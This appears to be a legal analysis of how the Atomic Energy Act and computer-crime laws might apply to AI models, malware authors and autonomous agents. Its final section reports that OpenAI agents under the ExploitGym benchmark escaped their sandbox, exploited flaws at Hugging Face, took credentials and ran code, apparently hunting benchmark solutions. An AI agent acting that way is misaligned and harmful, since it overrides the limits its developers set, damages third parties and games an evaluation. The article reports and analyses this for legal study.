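It is less certain that the company communicated the data. Its server sent the text, which is transmission in the ordinary sense, but nobody at the company chose the words or knew what they were, whereas Morland and his editor knew what they were about to print. A telephone company isn't responsible for secrets that callers exchange, but its equipment doesn't compose what they say, as the AI company's model does. A court would probably find that the company had transmitted the answer, and the dispute would then be about what the company had reason to believe.

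Officials would be more likely to investigate than to prosecute over a single answer. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

### Open weights that contain a design

Zhang and Henderson think a model's weights may become restricted data as soon as training encodes nuclear secrets in them in a form the public can retrieve, though this may apply only to the weights that hold the secrets. If the developer can prevent the model from revealing the secrets, only the outputs would be restricted. They treat open and hosted models differently because a company can filter the outputs of a model on its own servers but can hardly filter those of a model that other people run.

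Disclosure is easy to prove for an open-weight release, since the developer deliberately makes the file available to every foreign government. It is harder to say whether a file of numbers is "data concerning" the design of a weapon. An encrypted copy of a secret report is still the report, because anyone with the key can recover the text. If a model recites a secret design in answer to a plain question, its weights look much like that encrypted copy. But a model may contain no design and still be able to work one out under long questioning by an expert. That model is more like a capable physicist, and a person does not count as restricted data.

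The distinction based on filters is also hard to reconcile with the Act, which restricts information because of its subject, regardless of how well it is protected. If published weights are restricted data, identical weights on the developer's servers must be too, and the company would be sharing restricted data with every uncleared engineer who can copy the file. Filters are relevant to whether the company has disclosed anything to the public, which is a separate element. Even there they offer limited protection, since Zhang and Henderson themselves call safeguards added after training "fairly porous". A judge who saw that the argument made ordinary work at an AI company a crime might look for a narrower reading, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond*.

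### An agent that works it out alone

An AI research agent carries out long tasks with little supervision, for example by searching the literature, writing code and running simulations. If an agent derived a secret weapon design from unclassified material, the design would be restricted data under the plain wording of the Act, which does not require a human discoverer.

Zhang and Henderson compare models with Phillips, the Princeton student whose design for a bomb existed only on paper and was never tested. They expect the risk of crossing the Act's threshold to grow as models approach an undergraduate physicist's ability. Frontier models have since passed that level, and even before then Zhang and Henderson accepted that some models may have been "born secret".

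The rest of the offence is difficult to establish. If the design sits in a log that nobody has opened, the developer has not communicated it. If the agent posts its notes on a public website without being told to, the design has been disclosed, but prosecutors cannot charge the agent because it is not a legal person. They would have to attribute the disclosure to the developer or the customer, who may not have learned of it until later and would have had no reason to believe anything about data they did not know existed.

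### A paper on training methods

A paper that explains how to train models more cheaply, and has no nuclear content, is outside the Act because it contains no restricted data. This is true even if someone could use the method to build a model capable of designing a nuclear weapon, since the same reasoning would make a differential equations textbook restricted data. A hostile motive would not bring the paper under the Act either, because it would still contain no restricted data.

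The Institute for Law &amp; AI sketched a way to bring models, though not papers, under existing rules. The Department of Energy could issue regulations declaring that models which fail certain safety criteria are probably capable of producing restricted data. Their developers would then need permits under the system that has let companies handle restricted data since the 1950s, and the Attorney General could take developers without permits to court.

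The text of the Atomic Energy Act weighs against applying it to AI models because they might produce nuclear secrets. Congress defined a production facility by what its equipment can produce, but it defined restricted data by subject, with no similar test of capability. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether rules written for secrets also cover a machine that might produce them, and the more natural reading is that they do not.

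### What a developer has reason to believe

Zhang and Henderson's third step concerns the developer's state of mind. As they read the *Progressive* ruling, once Judge Warren was satisfied that the information could injure the country, he took it as given that the editors had reason to believe it could. He did not ask what the editors expected readers to do with the article. Zhang and Henderson add that AI companies have put their fears in writing. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it believed models were "substantially closer" to posing real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks than when it had first warned of them a year earlier. A company that publishes such a warning, they argue, will struggle to say it had no reason to believe its model could do harm.

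But the Act requires reason to believe that particular data *will* be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A warning that models in general could become dangerous is much less specific, and companies often publish such warnings alongside the tests and filters meant to reduce the danger. Treating the warnings as evidence of guilt would also give company lawyers a good reason to stop them. Warren's approach may not carry over to a criminal trial, because he was deciding on a temporary injunction and a jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The case was never decided on appeal, and his ruling binds no other judge.

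The Institute for Law & AI sees the same weakness for regulators, who want to act before a model's release, when it is hardest to prove that the developer had reason to believe anyone would use it to cause harm. The Institute ranked the Atomic Energy Act seventh of eleven groups of legal powers by their likely use for overseeing AI, and thought it "somewhat unlikely" to support a licensing system without new legislation. A lawsuit against a single open-weight release would be less ambitious and might be more likely to succeed.

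Such a lawsuit could still expose secrets. Mark and Scher note that trials over leaks carry this risk, so officials often handle leaks through internal discipline. Their example is Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 on suspicion of passing about 150 documents to Israel. The documents included restricted data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of using the Atomic Energy Act. To win an injunction against a model, the government would have to show a judge which of the model's answers were correct, and any hint of this that became public would help the people the government wanted to stop.

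### Federal law and state law

Finally, Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could displace state AI legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of certain large models liable for mass casualties from weapons built with the models' help, but the governor vetoed it. In their view, the Act already regulates nuclear information and has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law. A court could therefore find that Congress had occupied the field, which would displace even state rules that agree with the federal ones.

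This argument probably goes too far. The Act's section on cooperation with the states leaves them free to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages under state law over plutonium contamination at a licensed plant. A state court awarding damages after a catastrophe would be doing something similar. And the argument could displace only the nuclear part of a state law, leaving its rules on biological or chemical weapons in force. California has since enacted a different law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (cited in LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*). That law covers what companies must disclose about their own safety practices, which has even less to do with restricted data.

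### Classified tests of commercial models

In practice, the Act already prevents AI developers from fully checking their own models for nuclear secrets. Without access to restricted data, a company's staff cannot write questions about classified designs or tell whether a model's answers are correct. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, has the questions and the people cleared to judge the answers.

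The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it fail or misbehave, to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as weapons development. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot programme moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Firstpost, an Indian news site, noted that Anthropic had disclosed no findings because of the nature of the work. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether either model had revealed anything secret.

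According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, after a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's staff. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups, and announced the classifier in August 2025.

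According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, to avoid using customers' conversations, and the NNSA confirmed whether it had judged them correctly. CDO Magazine reports 96 per cent accuracy, or roughly a dozen errors in 300. This is weak evidence of how the classifier performs on real traffic, where so few people ask about weapons that false alarms could outnumber genuine cases even if their rate is low. Anthropic says the tool is working well on Claude. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with the NNSA.

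The government has since expanded its own capacity. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in 2026 the NNSA authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services. Its stated purpose is to support the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for using AI in science, but it could also make classified testing easier. In August 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, had taken a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

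Testing could also strengthen a case against a developer under the Act. A developer that publishes a model's weights after the NNSA has told it about a specific leak has a far more definite "reason to believe" than one that has published a general warning. Cautious lawyers might see that as a reason to avoid the tests. Zhang and Henderson worry that informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but leave smaller developers with no clear route. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, and to evaluate both open models and agents that might reconstruct secrets.

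### Copying the Act for AI research

The existing Act could apply to an AI model only through its language on nuclear weapons, so it could never control more than nuclear information. Congress could instead copy the Act's design in a new statute for AI. De La Bruyère (2025), a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, looks to the regulatory side of the 1954 Act, which let private companies develop nuclear technology under centralised federal oversight. Mark and Scher look to its secrecy rules and consider how Congress could classify research discoveries that make AI models more capable. They also examine requiring government approval before a model's release, and say they do not specifically endorse prioritising either policy.

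They find that no agency now has the power to classify sensitive AI research as such, and again conclude that Congress would have to legislate. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as proof that Congress can explicitly grant such a power over private as well as government work. They also point to the Act's "undue risk" test for declassification, and note that the Act, unlike the export rules, covers academic research. A separate and serious difficulty is whether free-speech law would allow a similar law for AI.

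Congress would have to choose how AI research becomes secret. It could follow the nuclear model, in which all information that fits a legal definition is secret from the moment it is created, or it could let officials classify particular findings. Automatic secrecy is faster but needs a clear definition, which Congress failed to find for nuclear science in 1946. A clear definition would be harder to write for AI, because the same training methods can improve a translation tool and a dangerous model. Classifying particular findings allows more judgement, but a researcher could post a finding online before any official had read it.

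Much of Mark and Scher's design is about speed. For a major regulation, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version can need another 90 days of review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting and answering comments. A separate law on government paperwork requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people identical questions. Mark and Scher give a total of 208 days for this, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the budget office's 60-day review is included.

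Agencies can already skip public comment on rules about military or foreign affairs, or when they show good cause. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a good-cause claim for rules on suspending the licences of pilots considered security risks, though the rules were issued more than a year after the attacks of September 2001. But courts usually read the good-cause exception narrowly, so Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions from all three procedures into the new statute. This would remove the steps through which researchers could object to a badly drawn category, when the system already hides much of the evidence for that category from them.

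Enforcement may be the larger problem. Mark and Scher accept that building AI requires far less specialised equipment and material than building a nuclear weapon, and that secrets are harder to keep on the internet. They cite Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who pleaded guilty after secret assessments of the war in Ukraine spread through Discord chat rooms in 2023. They conclude that enforcing secrecy in AI would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, without a robust classification scheme. Nuclear history suggests that even a robust scheme might not be enough, because control of plutonium and enriched uranium still held countries back after bomb designs had leaked. An AI law modelled on the Act that classified only research would have no comparable control over materials.

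## How does the law treat computer viruses?

The law has no general rule for malicious software, or malware, like the one in the Atomic Energy Act that can make information secret from the moment someone writes it down. Antivirus companies keep millions of samples, and university teachers have students take viruses apart. A person usually commits a crime by sending the code to a computer without its owner's permission, or by making or supplying it for that purpose.

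The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, describes a virus as a program that copies itself but needs a host, such as a file, and infects a computer only after someone runs or opens that file. A worm spreads without a host, but this difference rarely matters in law.

### The American damage offence

American prosecutors mainly use section 1030(a)(5) of Title 18, the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that deals with damage. The provision contains three offences.

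| Paragraph | What the offender does | State of mind about the damage | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intends it | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 year |
| (B) | Intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation | Is reckless about it | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 year |
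| (C) | Intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation | None needed, but the victim must suffer loss as well as damage | 1 year |

The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every machine connected to the internet. In 2001 Congress extended the term to computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communication.

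"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting files is damage, and so is flooding a website until customers cannot reach it. Copying a file leaves it intact and available, so prosecutors normally charge that under a different paragraph, which covers obtaining information. "Loss" means the victim's reasonable costs, including those of investigating, repairing the system and going without it.

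Transmission has a broad meaning. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), a federal appeals court considered an employee who had put a secure-deletion program on his work laptop before leaving the company. Judge Posner saw no difference between downloading such a program and loading it from a disc. Paragraph (A) also does not require the offender to get into the victim's computer, so it covers someone who overwhelms a server from outside. But the damage must be unauthorised, so the paragraph does not cover testers whom a bank hires to try to crash its system.

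The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers. An offender who intends the damage and recklessly causes a death can go to prison for life. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so investigators can act before a virus spreads. Victims can sue, but Congress barred suits under the act for negligent design or manufacture of software. A company that sells a program full of security holes is therefore not liable under the act, though a person who exploits them can be.

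None of the three offences applies to someone who merely writes or keeps malware. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists other offences under the act, including computer fraud, extortion and trafficking in passwords. The trafficking offence comes closest to a rule on tools, but it requires an intent to defraud and concerns passwords and "similar information" that allows unauthorised access to a computer. Prosecutors more often charge people who write malware with conspiracy or with helping those who use it. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, pleaded guilty in 2019 to charges over banking malware he had written years earlier. Prosecutors relied on his work with a partner who sold it.

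### The Morris worm

The act's first serious test was a worm whose author said he had not wanted to harm anything. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell who wanted to demonstrate weak security on the early internet. His worm could get into computers through flaws in a mail program and in a program that gave out information about users, through a feature that let trusted machines skip the password, or by guessing passwords.

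Morris designed the worm to use little computing time. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm first checked whether the machine already had a copy. He worried that administrators would program their machines to answer yes falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell, and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

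The 1986 wording then in force punished anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" governed the whole sentence, so the government had to prove he meant to cause harm. A House committee had given this reading some support by calling the offence "malicious damage", but the judges gave more weight to the drafting history. The 1984 version had stated the mental requirement twice, once for the access and once for the damage. Congress had kept only the first, so the judges concluded that an intruder was responsible for damage he did not intend.

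Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send mail to other machines on the network. The judges replied that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into other people's computers, rather than using the program to send or read mail. They also noted that the worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. They upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

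Congress rewrote the damage offence in 1994 and again in 1996, and the present version separates degrees of fault that the 1986 text did not distinguish. Today Morris would have a reasonable defence to paragraph (A), which requires intentional damage, because he tried to keep the worm from disrupting anything. His defence to paragraph (B), which covers reckless damage, would be poor. He knew that extra copies could crash a machine and still programmed the worm to make them, which looks like recklessness, and his release harmed far more than ten computers. Writing the worm and testing it on his own equipment would have been lawful then and still would be.

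### ILOVEYOU

On 4 May 2000, an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began to spread from the Philippines. Its attachment looked like a text file but was a short program. When opened, the program overwrote photographs and other files, tried to download a second program that collected passwords, and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. It reached millions of computers within days. Estimates of the damage ran to billions of dollars, but these are mostly guesses about lost working time.

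Investigators traced the program to Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for software that would steal internet passwords. He said at the time that he might have released the program by accident. Twenty years later he admitted to Geoff White, a British journalist, that he had written it.

The Philippines had no law against hacking or spreading viruses. Prosecutors instead used the Access Devices Regulation Act of 1998, which was written mainly to combat credit card fraud, and added a theft charge. The case resembled the British attempt to treat two hackers as forgers but failed at an earlier stage. In August 2000 the Department of Justice dropped the charges because it had concluded that the credit card law did not apply to hacking and that the evidence of theft was too weak.

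By then the Philippines did have a suitable law. The Electronic Commerce Act, signed in June 2000, made it a crime to introduce a virus into a computer system, punishable by six months to three years in prison. But the country's constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct, and de Guzman had acted in May. His conduct closely fit Section 1030, since he had sent out a program that destroyed data on American computers. But the United States could not extradite him, because its treaty with the Philippines covers only conduct that both countries treat as a crime, and he never stood trial.

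### What counts as a hacking tool

Eighteen months after ILOVEYOU, governments agreed a treaty that would help prevent such gaps, the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. Countries that join, which can include states outside Europe, must make it a crime to access computers, interfere with data or seriously hinder a system without right. Article 6 also covers tools, which raises a problem that doesn't arise with laws against breaking into computers.

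A password cracker tries one password after another until one works. Administrators run it on their own systems to find staff with weak passwords, and intruders run the same program on other people's systems, so the two uses can't be told apart from the code alone.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters feared a black market in hacking tools and wanted to stop it before anyone used the tools. They rejected covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, because they thought prosecutors could almost never prove that. They also rejected covering every program and relying on the owner's intent alone. Under their compromise, the program must be designed or adapted "primarily" for committing one of the listed offences, and the person who makes, sells, imports or distributes it must intend somebody to use it that way. The drafters expected the first requirement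 alone to exclude most dual-use tools. Article 6 also rules out liability for authorised testing and for protecting a system.

The password cracker would therefore normally be lawful. A program built to steal bank details would meet the first condition, but a researcher who kept a copy to study would not meet the second, because Article 6 makes possession an offence only with criminal intent. A country may also require that the person hold several such items.

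Members may also opt out of most of Article 6, as long as they punish trade in passwords and access codes. When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it reserved the right not to apply the rules on programs designed to damage data or disrupt systems. US criminal law on viruses therefore still depends mainly on what people do with them.

### The British rule

The UK Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act through the Police and Justice Act 2006. The section is not limited to tools made primarily for crime. It covers any "article", including any program or data in electronic form. A password cracker and a blank spreadsheet both qualify, so only the defendant's state of mind distinguishes a crime from ordinary business.

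Making or supplying an article is an offence if the person intends it to be used in a computer crime. Supplying it is also an offence if the person believes that such use is "likely". Obtaining it is an offence if the person intends to pass it on for that purpose or, since the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, to use it in such a crime themselves. The maximum sentence is two years. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, possession alone is not an offence.

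The word "likely" causes the most trouble for people who publish security tools. Someone who puts a password cracker on a public website can be fairly sure that one of its thousands of users will misuse it, though any particular download is probably innocent. Parliament did not say whether "likely" refers to misuse by any user or by a particular one. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers to consider what the program does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it, for instance by sending it only to a vetted list of security professionals. They should also consider whether the program is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels, and whether its author developed it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence. The last question is muddled, because "primarily" allows for other purposes and "sole" rules them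 out. It brings back something like the Budapest test, but only as guidance, which judges need not follow.

The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* criticises the British guidance as much vaguer than the American equivalent. The group wants a legal defence for well-meant security work, and it has a point, because a researcher under section 3A depends on a prosecutor's judgement about what she believed. The cases in the guidance involve much clearer misconduct. Lewys Martin, who attacked the websites of two universities and a police force, admitted a section 3A offence along with others. A teenager named Mudd sold a program that customers used for many of some 1.7 million attacks, but the offences he admitted were the attacks themselves, under sections 1 and 3, and hiding the proceeds.

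### The German rule

German law defines the prohibited tool by its purpose, though the meaning of that limit has been disputed. Section 202c of the criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a computer program whose purpose is to commit that offence. While the bill was pending, Stuckenberg warned the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in his *Stellungnahme* that even harmless everyday programs can serve a crime, so mere suitability for misuse must not be enough. He noted that the drafters of the Budapest Convention had carefully limited both the tools and the intent.

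According to Schuster (2008), in *Kritische Würdigung des „Hackerparagrafen“ 202c Abs. 1 Nr. 2 Strafgesetzbuch*, the German government contradicted itself on which programs the law covered. It said in its explanation of the bill that only a program's objective purpose counted, which Schuster thought would extend the law to dual-use tools. It took the opposite position in its later reply to the Bundesrat, the upper house. Security firms had reason to worry, because a program has no purpose apart from those of the people who write and use it.

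Three people, including the head of a security company and a university teacher, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to take up their cases but explained why they were not at risk of prosecution. Section 202c covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing such offences, and that intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or how its author advertises it. Being useful to criminals is not enough, so the section does not cover the password cracker.

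A tester may also need actual malware, perhaps from a disreputable website, to see whether a client's defences would stop it. That program falls within the definition, but the judges said that someone who obtains it for an authorised test is not preparing a crime. This protection weakens if the tester gives the program to a stranger and accepts that the stranger may misuse it.

An order refusing to hear a complaint does not bind other German courts as a full judgment would. In January 2013, a motion before a commission of the Bundestag (2013) still mentioned uncertainty among security companies and universities and called for a review of how the hacking laws affected the search for security flaws. The order had made prosecution unlikely, but the criminal statute's wording was less reassuring, and lawyers still had to explain it to the companies they advised.

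### The export control on intrusion software

Criminal law does little to restrain a company that openly sells hacking systems to a foreign police force, because the buyer's own government may have authorised the hacking. In the early 2010s, journalists and human rights groups found products from European firms such as Gamma and Hacking Team on the devices of activists and reporters. Governments responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each member then requires licences to export the listed goods under its own law.

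In December 2013 the group added an entry on "intrusion software". To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, tools for taking software apart, and copy-protection systems.

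Members listed systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. A spyware company needs a licence to export its control console, but not for the spyware that lands on the victim's phone. If the spyware itself were controlled, a traveller with an infected laptop would be exporting a controlled item at every border. But members also listed technology, meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software, and that entry brought the control much closer to ordinary research.

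The European Union applied the new entries from the end of 2014. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule in May 2015. It proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. Officials would also generally refuse licences for products that included or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

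BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Security researchers who find a flaw often write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that it is real. They send the details to the software's maker, who may be abroad, or discuss them with foreign colleagues, which American rules treat as an export even within the same office. BIS replied that information about a flaw would not need a licence, but information on how to turn it into a reliable exploit might. Engineers often need that information to repair the flaw. Google estimated that it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

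The rules did not cover published information, so a researcher could post a working exploit publicly without a licence but might need one to send it privately to the company that could fix the flaw. This was the most damaging objection, because the draft would have encouraged the more dangerous choice. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and colleagues had raised a deeper objection in 2014. They argued that the definition described techniques used in both attack and defence, since software that patches a running program also changes the program's normal course of execution.

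Supporters of the control could reply that without some rule on know-how, a spyware firm might export its methods instead of its product. The American government nevertheless backed away from its own draft and announced in early 2016 that it would seek to renegotiate the entry. After a largely unsuccessful first round, Wassenaar members agreed the main changes in December 2017. They replaced the broad words about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control". They also exempted technology that people exchange to respond to a cyber incident or for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. A note also excluded software that only provides basic updates.

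BIS issued its rule in October 2021, more than seven years after the original agreement, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule still requires a licence for every country except Canada, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send the listed items to most destinations without applying for one. The exception does not cover countries under the heaviest American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea, or most government customers in countries that raise national security or weapons concerns, including China and Russia. It also generally excludes private customers in China and Russia, though companies may still deal with them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know or have reason to know that somebody will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

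The protection that the final rule gives defenders therefore depends less on how it describes the software than on who receives the item and why, which are closer to the questions a criminal court would ask. A password cracker is not covered unless it was specially designed for the listed functions, and published tools are not covered whatever their design. The words "specially designed" also help keep general-purpose software outside the rule even if it is good at writing exploits, as AI models now are.

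There is little public evidence that the export-control entry for intrusion software has stopped much spyware. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export permit in 2016, which shows that a licensing government can use the control when it wants to. In the best-known American action, the Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware firms NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List in November 2021, which did not require a definition of intrusion software.

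## Does the law on hacking cover AI models and agents?

Most hacking offences depend on what a person does with a program and what they intend, so these offences apply to someone who uses an AI model to write malware much as they apply to someone who writes it by hand. They apply poorly to a developer who publishes a capable model, and even more poorly to an AI agent that breaks into a computer nobody told it to attack.

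### Writing malware with a model

Someone who asks a model for ransomware and sends the result to a hospital has knowingly transmitted a program and intended damage. The American offence does not depend on who wrote the program, so the model's help is no defence. In countries that also punish making malware, the user commits a crime before sending it. Japan's criminal code, for example, forbids creating a virus to run on other people's computers against their wishes. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a suspended prison sentence to Ryuki Hayashi, a man with no technical background who had used publicly available chatbots to write ransomware.

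The model's developer is harder to convict. Under American law an accomplice must know about the crime and intend to help it succeed, so a general awareness that some customers are criminals is not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's accounts, although they knew its supporters used their services. An AI company with millions of customers is in a similar position until its staff learn about a particular customer's crime. If they discover that a customer is running an extortion scheme and deliberately keep helping him, prosecutors could charge them and the company as accomplices.

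A developer that monitors its customers therefore runs a greater risk of criminal liability than one that doesn't. Judges limit the advantage of not monitoring with the rule on wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. British prosecutors would have an easier test to meet, because supplying code is an offence if the supplier believes that criminal use is likely. But someone at the company has to hold that belief, and normally no employee reads the code a hosted model writes before the customer receives it.

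A seller who adapts a model for criminals has a much weaker defence. In 2023 someone used hacking forums to advertise WormGPT, a chatbot reportedly built on an open-weight model, as a tool without the usual restrictions. The advertising alone would be strong evidence of the criminal purpose that the Budapest Convention and the German court require.

### Publishing a model that can exploit flaws

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose model that can find an unknown flaw in a web server and write working code to exploit it. The American export entry on intrusion software covers software "specially designed" or modified for the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software. The model can generate such software, so whether the entry covers it depends on the meaning of "specially designed". The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's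 rules on dual-use exports, define that term in two steps, which lawyers call catch and release.

The definition covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function. Commerce officials have said this means a direct causal link that is central to the function. A model's ability to write exploits comes largely from its general programming ability, which also lets it write accounting software. The developer can therefore argue that none of the model's properties are peculiarly responsible for exploits. That argument is weaker if the developer trained the model on thousands of exercises in breaking into computers.

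Software that meets the first step can still be excluded if its maker developed it as a general-purpose product, without knowing that it was for use with a particular type of product. The maker has to prove this with documents written during development, such as design notes and marketing plans. Most AI companies could produce many documents describing an assistant for every kind of work. A company that fine-tunes a model for attacking networks, meaning that it trains the model further on that narrow task, would have documents describing that specific purpose. The entry also covers software modified for the listed functions.

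The regulations also favour the developer by defining software as programs, which may not include a file of weights. They exclude published software too, so an open-weight release would escape control even if the developer had designed the model for hacking. However, a separate entry covers technical know-how for developing intrusion software, and it has no "specially designed" test. If a hosted model sends a foreign customer detailed instructions for building such software, that may therefore count as an export of controlled technology, unless an exception applies, even though the model itself is uncontrolled.

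The criminal laws on hacking tools mostly do not cover general AI models. A general model is not "primarily" designed for crime, as the Budapest Convention requires, and its developer did not build it with the criminal intention that the German court looked for. The British offence covers any program or data, so model weights qualify, and a developer whose own tests show that a model could help attackers can hardly deny expecting some misuse. Whether that amounts to believing misuse is "likely" depends on whose misuse counts, which Parliament left open. The prosecutors' guidance would favour the developer of a model with many lawful uses, especially if the developer first gave it only to vetted security firms.

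### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. The agents got out of their sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

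IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one that exposed credentials and another that let them run their own code on a production server. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to such benchmarks.

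Hugging Face contained the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose models were responsible. In *The five-day gap*, Cameron notes that OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was certain that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The most natural charge is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

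| Element | Facts at Hugging Face | Case against OpenAI and its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Protected computer | Servers connected to the internet | Met |
| Access | Agents used stolen credentials and ran code on a production server | Disputed, because no employee directed them there |
| Lack of authorisation | Hugging Face gave no permission | Met; OpenAI could authorise attacks only on its own systems |
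| Information obtained | Five datasets, credentials and some operational records | Met |
| Intent | The test's instructions did not include attacking Hugging Face | Probably not met |

Prosecutors cannot charge the agents. The offence applies to "whoever" commits it, which in federal law includes companies as well as individuals. The act separately defines "person" to include any "legal or other entity", but everything else in that definition is a human being or an organisation, so it would be hard to argue that "other entity" covers an AI agent. Courts also cannot fine or imprison software.

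In 1986 Congress changed the hacking law's mental requirement for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files. The Senate committee said the access must have been the person's "conscious objective". OpenAI's engineers intended to run a hacking test on their own systems. California accuses OpenAI of carelessness and deception, but reports of its complaint do not describe a plan to break into Hugging Face.

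A company normally commits a federal crime through an employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If no employee had the necessary intent, the company usually has none either. A prosecutor might argue that the software was the company's agent, but in the common law of agency an agent must be a legal person, which a program is not, even if it is called an "agent".

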